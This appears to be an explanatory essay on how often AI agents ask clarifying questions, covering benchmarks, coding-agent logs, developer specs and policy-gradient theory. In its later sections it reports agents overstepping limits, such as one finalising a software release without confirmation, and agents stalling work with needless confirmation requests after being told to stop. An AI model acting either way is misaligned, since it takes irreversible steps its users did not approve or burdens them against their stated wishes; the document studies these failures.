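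$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it filled 61% of the gaps. It solved 39% of these tasks within three attempts, compared with 91% when it had all the information. On the software tasks, no model filled more than 37% of the gaps or solved more than 10% of the tasks. Precision, the share of questions that were useful, ranged from 26% to 57% across both kinds of task. A model can therefore miss useful questions while also asking many useless ones, and training it simply to ask more often would correct only the first fault.

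*When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces the benchmark AskBench and a way to train models on such tasks. The paper uses a checklist of what the model needs to learn from the user. Its needless-question score is the share of conversations in which the model keeps asking after completing the checklist, so the score misses irrelevant questions asked earlier. A second score catches premature answers by measuring how often the model completed the checklist before answering. On another set of tasks, the researchers record how often a model asks about vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly. A model that always asks would do well on the vague tasks and fail the clear ones.

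Small games allow a finer test because researchers can check what the model would have done without asking. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a person describes one of three coloured grids and the model has to identify it. The researchers told the models to ask if they were uncertain. In about 480 rounds, GPT-5-mini asked 13% of the time and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked 24% of the time. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked.

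One of the researchers' measures counts every question as a success, so a model could score 100% by always asking. Their comparison with an earlier run, in which the models couldn't ask, is more informative. In that run, GPT-5-mini was right on 91% of all rounds but only 71% of those it later asked about, so it tended to ask about the harder ones. It could have guessed most of these correctly, but asking could still be justified. With the earlier penalty of 0.1 per question, a 71% chance of being right is low enough to make asking worthwhile if the answer resolves the uncertainty. Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed no such pattern in these rounds, having been right on 78% of those it asked about and 77% overall. In the full set of nearly 12,000 rounds, however, it asked somewhat more often about the ones it found hard.

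### Asking the wrong thing

If researchers write the questions themselves, they can test how well a model chooses a question without requiring it to think of one. In the planning tasks of *QuestBench* (2025), the model sees a goal, a partial description of the starting situation and a list of questions, each about whether some fact is true. If it doesn't have enough information to settle on a plan, it has to pick the question that would supply what is missing. According to Tang and colleagues, each QuestBench problem has a single missing variable. The model picks only one question, so it cannot ask needless extra ones.

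Models often do worse when they have to write their own questions. Ali and colleagues judged only 42% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 116 questions relevant to the task. In one round, the speaker had described the target as having a dark purple middle square, and the model asked which grid the speaker meant, which restated the task without identifying what was unclear. It would have been better to ask whether the speaker meant the darkest of the purple squares.

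Sometimes an agent has to do some work before it can see what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it filled fell from 61% to 11%. A request might mention "quick pit stops", for example, and the agent would have to look at the data to find that nothing there defines "quick".

### How long an answer stays useful

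An agent that looks around first can also ask too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by controlling when the answer arrived. In 84 tasks with missing information, they prevented the agent from asking. Instead, they inserted a message with the missing facts after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model typically needed with complete instructions.

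The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests short tasks with external tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software. The "goal" is what the user wants the agent to produce, the "input" is the data it should use, and a "constraint" is a rule or threshold it must respect.

| Missing information | Known from start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
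|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

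On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but about three quarters of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, but its benefit was already small by 30% on MCP-Atlas and lasted to the end on SWE-Bench Pro. Information about constraints made no difference on MCP-Atlas, where agents did equally badly with and without it, and its value declined gradually on SWE-Bench Pro.

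The paper also states that an answer in the second half of the work is worse than no answer. Its results support this for inputs on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints were all better than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so the exact windows are uncertain. It seems safe to conclude that early answers are usually worth more than late ones, especially answers about the goal.

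In a further 300 sessions of simulated office tasks, again with information missing, agents could ask questions whenever they liked. Three models from late 2025 each did 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues say GPT-5.2 asks too much, but they did not count needless questions. Their conclusion that the models ask about goals too late also depends largely on the other benchmarks, because even complete instructions helped only a little on these office tasks.

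### Ignoring the answer

To find out whether models understand the answers they get, Li and colleagues gave each agent a written test on the client's requirements after the conversation. The models understood most of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, explaining them wrongly 3–6% of the time and incompletely 2–15% of the time.

A model can also understand a requirement and fail to carry it out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that its program should report an error on malformed input, but the program turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list and carried on. Across the nine models, 6–8% of all requirements had a correct explanation but failed the corresponding test.

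When the models could keep questioning the client while they wrote the software, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. An ideal agent would do no worse in this setting, since it could still ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new information. Whatever the cause, these models would have earned less reward in the more interactive setting.

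The grid game provides the clearest case of wasted answers. A person answered all 116 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's questions, restating the description more clearly when a question was irrelevant. The model then identified the right grid in 86 of those rounds, compared with 90 without asking, and its confidence rose slightly. The four-round difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the answers helped. For a model like this, asking rarely could be the best policy available.

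### Simulated and human users

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to play the user, which affects how useful a question is. Tang and colleagues compared an ordinary simulator with 19 people, who played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulator's. People often just said that the plan was wrong, and their replies were about a third shorter than the simulator's.

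The researchers then built a second simulator that imitates these habits and omits the correcting fact 48% of the time, and they used it for their main results. The choice of operator affects results in ways that are hard to predict. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked with people, 33% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 49% with the ordinary simulator, but slightly more of its final plans failed with people. Missing information was a serious problem with both, since only 6% of first plans failed when people gave all the facts at the start.

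Other benchmarks have even more helpful users. In SWE-Clar, a second model checks the client's replies for errors before the agent sees them, and in the 300 office sessions the simulated user always supplied exactly the missing information. Real users misread questions, forget things and answer only part of what they were asked. A question is less useful when the answer is less reliable, so a model that seems to ask a perfect client too few questions may be closer to the right number with a real one.

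### From low scores to causes

How often a model asks depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions, so we have to allow for the harness before blaming training for a low rate of asking. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses. On runs with unclear or missing information, the models asked in an average of 26.6% in the NullClaw harness and 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. The model's weights were the same in both harnesses, so training cannot explain the difference.

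Even when models score differently in the same harness, we can't tell from the scores which stage of training caused the difference. GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3 Flash differ in their data, preference training and reinforcement learning. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would be more useful.

Trinh and colleagues made such a comparison with Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. During training, the model received 0.3 for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it received up to 1 more, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Its precision and recall improved on tasks it had not seen, and it solved more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to ask better questions when the questions themselves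 are rewarded. But the model received no reward for solving the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding only the final result would have made it ask more or fewer questions.

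## Records of real use and developers' instructions

Benchmark designers hide information on purpose, so they know when an agent needs to ask. Real users leave things out too, but they also notice mistakes and change their minds. Logs of their conversations show how often assistants ask and how often users correct them.

### Chat assistants

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared people's conversations with OpenAI models, taken from WildChat and Bing Chat, with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which another person played the assistant. The researchers had a language model label the purpose of each turn, after checking its labels against their own on a small sample. The label "clarifying" covered both asking what someone meant and clearing up a misunderstanding.

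| Share of the speaker's turns | With a language model | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects the assistant or restates the request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's main finding is that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison were users, who have a different role in a conversation from assistants. The human assistants clarified as rarely as the models.

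However, many questions that we would call clarifying probably received another label, "follow-up", which covers requests for more information. Even the human annotators often disagreed at first about how to label a question. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. This difference is better evidence that the models asked too few questions, although the conversations also differed in their tasks.

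The models often gave long answers instead of asking, which can be reasonable. If someone wants the phone number of "the Cambridge office", the assistant can give both numbers. If reading past the wrong one lowers the answer's value by 0.05, giving both scores 0.95, compared with 0.9 for asking first at our usual penalty of 0.1. Giving both answers works less well for a 20-page report, and not at all if the agent has to send a confidential file to one of the offices.

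Misunderstandings tended to cluster. In WildChat, 12% of opening turns were corrections or restatements, but the rate was 30% for turns that immediately followed another correction or restatement. Among users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or restating a request from the previous half hour. We can't conclude that an early clarifying question would have prevented the later misunderstandings, because a difficult request could have caused all of them.

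It is also hard to tell in advance which requests will go wrong. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the user's message alone, whether the user's next turn would signal trouble or progress. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An assistant that used these predictions to decide when to ask clarifying questions would question many people whose requests would have gone well anyway.

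### Coding agents

Coding agents do more work between messages, so a wrong assumption can waste more of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but questions increased faster. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

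Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessarily or at the wrong moments. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions would still ask more often on them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

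*SWE-chat* calls the difference from Anthropic's results surprising. One possible reason is that the two studies counted questions differently. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool, which gives the user a menu of answers. If it counted only these calls, it missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic had Claude classify why it had stopped, which could include both kinds. The users also differed. Anthropic's data covers everyone who used Claude Code interactively, while *SWE-chat* attracts early adopters, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

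The mix of tasks also affects how often agents ask. In *SWE-chat*, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted them to write or change code, and in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test. A product whose users mostly want explanations would therefore have a lower rate of asking, even with the same model.

A single rate also combines different kinds of questions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by stops to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Others were to request passwords or access (12%) or approval (11%).

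Claude Code also has a planning mode in which it shows the user a plan before changing any code, so the user can redirect it first. In *SWE-chat*, the step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Showing a plan is a tentative move that reveals what the user wants, but it doesn't count towards the 3%.

### Which corrections a question might have prevented

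Users in *SWE-chat* pushed back after about 46% of prompts. This is weak evidence that the agent should have asked far more often, because Baumann and colleagues count bug reports and changes of mind as pushback, and a question beforehand would prevent few of these. The figure is also rough, because the language model that labelled the prompts agreed with human annotators only 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback.

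In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions, including some from *SWE-chat*, for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. The developer had left an important gap in the instructions in 44% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes. For example, one agent read "pagination" as a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages.

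A clarifying question would most plausibly have helped in these cases. In another 11% of episodes, the agent acted before learning enough about the project and might have done better to read more files. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke a rule the developer had already stated, and asking about that rule would only have annoyed the developer.

These shares depend on judgements about causes, which are hard to make from a log. Two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample, and the language model could not determine it in 27% of all episodes.

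Even with perfect labels, we could not tell how often the agent should have asked. Suppose an agent receives 100 ambiguous requests and guesses 95 correctly. The log contains five corrections, and nothing marks the other 95 requests as ambiguous. If we looked only at the corrections, we would conclude that the agent should have asked every time. But if a right guess scores 1, a wrong guess 0, and asking first 0.9, guessing scored 0.95 on average, which is better than asking every time.

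The opposite error is also possible, because users don't always complain. Some fix the code themselves or give up, and *SWE-chat* has no logs of sessions whose output the user abandons entirely. Others may accept the wrong thing without noticing.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The first version's defaults, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included asking clarifying questions "when necessary" and supporting the different needs of interactive chat and use by other programs. By February 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule on questions had become to state assumptions and to ask "when appropriate".

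Stating an assumption is a useful compromise between asking a question and guessing silently. The assistant can write "I've assumed you mean the Massachusetts office" and carry on, so the user only has to reply if the assumption is wrong.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more detail for agents, using the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. This resembles reasoning about the value of information, since the model is told to focus on uncertainty that would change what it does.

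*Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also lists asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the behaviours that make Claude annoying and less useful. Anthropic uses this document in training, so these instructions may affect Claude even when they are not in its prompt.

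Neither company specifies how sure a model should be before it acts. "Genuine ambiguity" could mean a 10% or a 40% chance of guessing wrong. A low rate of asking therefore rarely contradicts the written rules, but it doesn't show that the developer intended it.

### The case for asking rarely

A developer could begin to defend a low rate of clarifying questions by arguing that most mistakes do little harm. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who sees a wrong guess can often correct it within a minute. Tang, Chen and colleagues studied 16,118 episodes and found that in 90.5% of them the developer lost only effort and trust. Only 11 caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system.

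An agent should ask less often when users can easily correct its mistakes. Suppose a wrong first attempt loses 0.3 because the user must explain the mistake and wait for another attempt, while a question still loses 0.1. If the agent's chance of being wrong is $q$, guessing loses $0.3q$ on average, so the agent should ask only when $q$ is above one third. In our original example, where a wrong report was worthless, it should ask whenever $q$ is above 0.1.

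Users also seem to dislike being interrupted. Claude Code normally requires approval for each action, but users can turn this off. According to Anthropic, new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to prefer to step in when something goes wrong rather than approve each action beforehand. Tang, Chen and colleagues also found developers telling agents not to ask for confirmation, sometimes repeatedly.

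Some companies openly design for this preference. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions. The company reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption, and that this matches the behaviour it wanted. These interruptions are about what the agent may do rather than what the user meant, but they take up the user's attention just as clarifying questions do.

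Finally, an agent may have nobody to ask. Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models, and judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of their tool calls. This is probably an overestimate, since its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. In at least a quarter of the calls, then, a question might have stopped the work.

### What a design choice leaves unexplained

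These arguments can justify asking few questions, but those few should be the most useful ones. In practice, agents often ask poor questions. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines one project in which a person worked with coding agents to speed up programs for graphics chips. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop. The agent seems to have been seeking permission to finish more than information. The project's large gains came after the person rejected a supposed limit or directed the agent to another part of the system.

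This is a single project, but similar problems appear in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents with simulated users, where 53% of the questions concerned something the user had already stated. In real sessions, some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, while others took serious steps without it. Tang, Chen and colleagues report that in one of the 11 episodes with lasting damage, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. A developer who generally preferred fewer interruptions would not choose this pattern.

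Tang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks more than attention to what developers have asked for. This would fit an objective failure, but they studied logs rather than training, and the same behaviour could come from poor learning or the product's instructions. The benchmarks discussed earlier showed that changing the harness alone can triple how often a model asks.

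Claude Code's rate of asking is a particularly poor guide to what reinforcement learning alone would produce, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. Without that training, Claude might ask even less often, or about as often if training on final outcomes had already taught it to ask.

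## What the policy gradient does with a question whose payoff comes later

Policy-gradient training can reward a question whose payoff comes much later, because the final score counts towards every earlier action in the rollout. But that reward depends on how the current policy uses the answer, and a competent policy might use it much better. If a model asks "Which Cambridge?" and then ignores the reply, training makes the question less likely, even though a better model ought to ask it.

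The gradient is correct here, because asking does lower the current policy's average score. *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar, 2018) proves that the policy-gradient formula still holds when part of the situation is hidden, so hidden facts do not bias it either. But the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current policy, and asking may raise the score only after a large change.

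Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give a formula that shows where learning slows down. It applies to a simple softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and makes actions with larger numbers more likely:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a).$$

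Here $V$ is the average return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in situation $s$, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ there, and $A(s,a)$ is that action's advantage under the current policy. Training therefore changes an action's probability slowly if the situation seldom arises or the policy seldom takes the action. A user replies "Massachusetts" only if the model asks, so a model that rarely asks gets little practice at using replies, and while it uses them badly, it gains little by asking.

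### The two offices as a learning problem

Suppose again that the user is equally likely to mean either office, that the right report is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that asking subtracts 0.1. Let $p$ be the probability that the model asks, and $u$ the probability that it writes about the right office after the reply. A model that ignores the reply has $u=0.5$. The average reward is

$$J=(1-p)\cdot 0.5+p\,(u-0.1),$$

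so asking beats guessing only if $u$ is above 0.6.

Now give the model one adjustable number for each skill, $x$ for asking and $y$ for using the reply, and turn them into probabilities with the logistic function, $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $u=1/(1+e^{-y})$. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}=p(1-p)(u-0.6),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y}=p\,u(1-u).$$

While $u$ is below 0.6, training makes questions rarer. It always improves the use of replies, but at a rate proportional to $p$.

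The table shows training for a model that initially ignores replies and follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so 17 units of time is 170 updates at a step size of 0.1.

| Starting chance of asking | Time until asking begins to pay | Time until the model asks half the time | The same, if it used every reply correctly from the start |
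|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 98 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 170 | 890 | 270 |

The model does eventually learn to ask. Before $u$ reaches 0.6, $x$ falls by at most 0.08, whatever its starting value, so the chance of asking never drops by more than about 8%. After that, the chance rises towards 1. But a model that starts out asking a tenth as often takes about ten times as long to reach the turning point. Much of the delay comes simply from asking so rarely, since even a model that handles every reply perfectly needs 270 units of time from a starting rate of 0.01. Having to learn to use the replies roughly triples that time.

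### Training on samples

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. If GRPO samples groups of eight, 43% of groups contain no rollout that asks when $p=0.1$, and 92% contain none when $p=0.01$. These groups give no information about asking. All eight rollouts made the same choice and their advantages sum to zero, so their effects on $x$ cancel out. They also contain no replies, so $y$ doesn't change.

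When the model does ask, a single score can discourage the question and improve the use of the reply at the same time. At the start, with $p=0.1$ and $u=0.5$, the average reward is 0.49. If the model asks and picks the right office, it earns 0.9, an advantage of 0.41. If it picks the wrong one, it earns −0.1, an advantage of −0.59. The two results are equally likely, so the question has an average advantage of −0.09 and the model learns to ask less often. But both results improve its use of the reply, because the success makes correct use more likely and the failure makes incorrect use less likely.

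At $p=0.01$, a thousand rollouts contain only about ten questions. A few unlucky results can lower the rate further, which leaves even fewer questions to learn from. If training ends before the rate recovers, the result looks just like a permanent bias against asking, although this example involves only a delay and a shortage of data.

Models can start reinforcement learning with very low rates of asking clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on example conversations that included clarifying questions. Before any reinforcement learning, neither model asked for clarification once in a test of 1,952 questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous.

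### When one question depends on another

The delay is longer when questions pay only together. In the earlier currency example, the assistant needs to know where both the user and the client are, and one answer without the other is useless. Suppose the model uses answers perfectly. Let $p_1$ be its chance of asking about the user, and $p_2$ its chance of going on to ask about the client. The average reward is

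$$J=0.5-0.1\,p_1+0.4\,p_1p_2.$$

Asking about the user raises the expected reward only once $p_2$ is above 0.25. If both chances start at 0.1, the exact gradient roughly halves $p_1$ before raising it, which takes about 330 time units, compared with 17 for the single question.

The policy gradient can also keep the model from ever learning to ask. Suppose the model has a single probability of asking, $p$, which applies to each of the two questions independently. The average reward becomes $0.5-0.2p+0.5p^2$, which falls as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.2. Even with the exact gradient, a model that starts at $p=0.1$ learns to stop asking and earns 0.5, although always asking both questions would earn 0.8. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn that gradient ascent can fail in this way whenever the average return has more than one peak.

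A language model's context shows whether it has already asked about the user, so its behaviour can depend on that rather than follow one general tendency. But it uses the same weights for both decisions, so its behaviour probably lies between these two cases.

### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, analyse the link between asking questions and using the answers in language-model agents. They report a state in training runs, which they call "information self-locking", where an agent neither seeks useful information nor absorbs what it gets. They divide the agent's behaviour into action selection, which determines what evidence arrives, and belief tracking, which determines how the agent's beliefs change in response.

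The measure of action selection, $I$, is the average increase in the probability of the truth for an ideal reasoner that chose actions as the agent does and updated perfectly on the results. The measure of belief tracking, $C$, is the sum of every increase in the agent's own probability of the truth during a rollout, averaged over rollouts. In the Cambridge case, the reply raises an ideal reasoner's probability of the right office from 0.5 to 1, so $I=0.5p$. If we treat $u$ as the model's own confidence in the right office after the reply, $C=p(u-0.5)$.

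The main result, Theorem 3.4, applies when $I$ and $C$ are both below small thresholds, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. For a small step size $\eta$, it limits how much one update can raise them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta^+ I\\ \Delta^+ C\end{pmatrix}\le\eta\begin{pmatrix}0&\alpha\\ \beta_I&\beta_C\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}I\\ C\end{pmatrix}+o(\eta).$$

Here $\Delta^+$ counts only increases, $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the problem, and $o(\eta)$ is an error that becomes negligible for small steps. The top row means that training can improve the agent's questions only in proportion to how well the agent already tracks beliefs. This matches the Cambridge example, where $C=0$ at the start and training does not make questions more likely. The bottom row means that belief tracking can improve in proportion to the information the agent gets and to how well it already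 tracks beliefs.

Zou and colleagues also calculate a minimum number of updates before the agent can leave the locked region:

$$K=\frac{1}{\eta m}\log\frac{\varepsilon+\rho\eta}{I_0+\rho\eta},\qquad m=\max(\alpha,\beta_I+\beta_C),$$

where $I_0$ is the starting value of $I$ and $\rho$ allows for the error term. If $I_0$ is already at $\varepsilon$ or above, the minimum is zero. Because of the logarithm, this guaranteed delay is fairly short. If we ignore $\rho\eta$, an agent that starts at a hundredth of the threshold has to wait only twice as long as one that starts at a tenth. In the Cambridge example it waits about ten times as long, because $p$ grows in proportion to $p^2$ when it is small. The theorem allows growth proportional to $p$, which is much faster. It also gives no reason to think that an agent will stay locked for ever.

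The theorem makes the strong assumption that expected reward depends only on the agent's final belief, so questions carry no penalty and skill at writing the report doesn't matter. It also makes the strong assumption that harmful changes in belief don't depend on which action the agent chose. The second assumption is doubtful for models that get confused by conversation, as the coding agents in SWE-Clar seemed to be when they could keep questioning the client while they worked.

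Another assumption is that the average progress in belief after any action is at most a constant times $C$. Suppose a model asks in 1% of rollouts but always understands the reply, so each question raises its belief by 0.5. Then $C$ is 0.005, and the constant must be at least 100. The constant also multiplies $\alpha$, so a value this large makes the limit on learning very loose. The theorem therefore limits learning more tightly for a model that asks often but learns little from the replies than for one that rarely asks but would use the answers well.

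The analysis also updates each skill separately, whereas a real update changes both through shared weights. The proof of the escape time assumes that $C$ starts no higher than $I$, which the stated result omits. It also assumes that the agent's gains in belief cannot exceed what an ideal reasoner would get from the same questions. A model can exceed this limit by thinking longer about facts it already has, or by repeatedly losing and regaining confidence in the right answer. The theorem is best read as describing how a trap could work, and only training runs can show whether models fall into it.

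### Plateaus without any questions

Similar delays appear in problems that don't involve questions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a softmax policy eventually becomes optimal if it follows the exact gradient with small enough steps and training sometimes starts from each possible situation. Conversations don't meet the last condition, because they start with a request and reach the user's reply to a question only if the model asks one.

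Learning can also take a very long time. One of their examples is a chain in which an agent must choose the right one of four actions at every step to reach the only reward. An agent that chooses at random has about one chance in a million of getting ten steps right. They prove that, for long enough chains, the gradient shrinks exponentially with length, even though the policy is far from optimal and tries every action.

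Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, for a single decision, the policy falls short of the best reward by at most $1/(c^2t)$ after $t$ updates, where $c$ is the best action's lowest probability at any point in training. If this probability is ten times lower, the bound takes a hundred times as many updates to reach the same value.

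How quickly policy-gradient training finds the best action depends on the starting policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it converges quickly. If it starts with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the action worth 0.9 gets larger updates than the best one and becomes the most likely action for a while. In the same way, a policy that starts out more likely to guess could be slow to learn to ask a question when a guess is worth almost as much.

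One remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. Mei and colleagues prove that this makes convergence exponentially fast, though to a slightly more random policy than the best one. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a stronger version that penalises the policy as any action's probability approaches zero.

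*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) contains the most extreme result. It describes a chain of situations in which the agent can take a safe reward of about 0.5 or continue along a path that is eventually worth almost 1. Until the agent has learned what to do further along the path, the safe reward looks better, and the probability of continuing keeps falling. The time needed to learn each situation is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the one two places further along. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 100 updates, the one two places earlier takes at least 1,000, and the one two places before that at least 32,000. Nobody has shown that conversations have this structure, but a long interview in which early questions matter only because of later ones would resemble it.

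These delays depend partly on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to compensate for rare actions and situations. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, the number of updates it needs doesn't depend on the number of situations or actions. Under this method, $x$ in the Cambridge example changes at a rate of $u-0.6$ and $y$ at a rate of 1, whatever the value of $p$. The model takes about 7 units to reach asking half the time if it starts from $p=0.1$, and about 13 if it starts from $p=0.01$. These units aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the starting rate now makes much less difference. Li, Wei and colleagues regard PPO as a descendant of the natural policy gradient, so Li, Wei and colleagues' result doesn't apply directly to PPO. Rescaling doesn't help when the sampled rollouts contain no questions.

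### Interference from clear requests

Most training tasks may not need a question, and learning to answer directly can make a model worse at asking. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies a small problem with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different right action. We can think of one situation as a clear request, which the model should answer, and the other as an ambiguous request, where it should ask. The right action is rewarded immediately, so delay is not a factor.

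The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and a shared one for its preference between answering and asking. Training on clear requests shifts the shared preference towards answering. If the model masters these requests first, it will rarely ask when it starts learning to handle ambiguous ones. Its learning signal is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is its success rate on ambiguous requests. If it instead learned from examples of the right action, the signal would be proportional to $1-q$, which is a hundred times larger at $q=0.01$.

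In the simulations, about a fifth of the training runs hit a plateau where learning almost stopped. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network or when the data came from a policy that chose actions at random. A language model cannot easily have separate networks for clear and ambiguous requests, because it would first have to classify each request.

### When sampled rewards barely vary

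Training also stalls when every rollout gets nearly the same score. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for an input $\mathbf{x}$,

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(\mathbf{x};\theta)\rVert\le 6\,L\,g\;\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3},$$

where $V(\mathbf{x};\theta)$ is the average reward for that input, $L$ is the length of the output, $g$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights, and $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100, however poor the average reward is. They prove a similar result for PPO.

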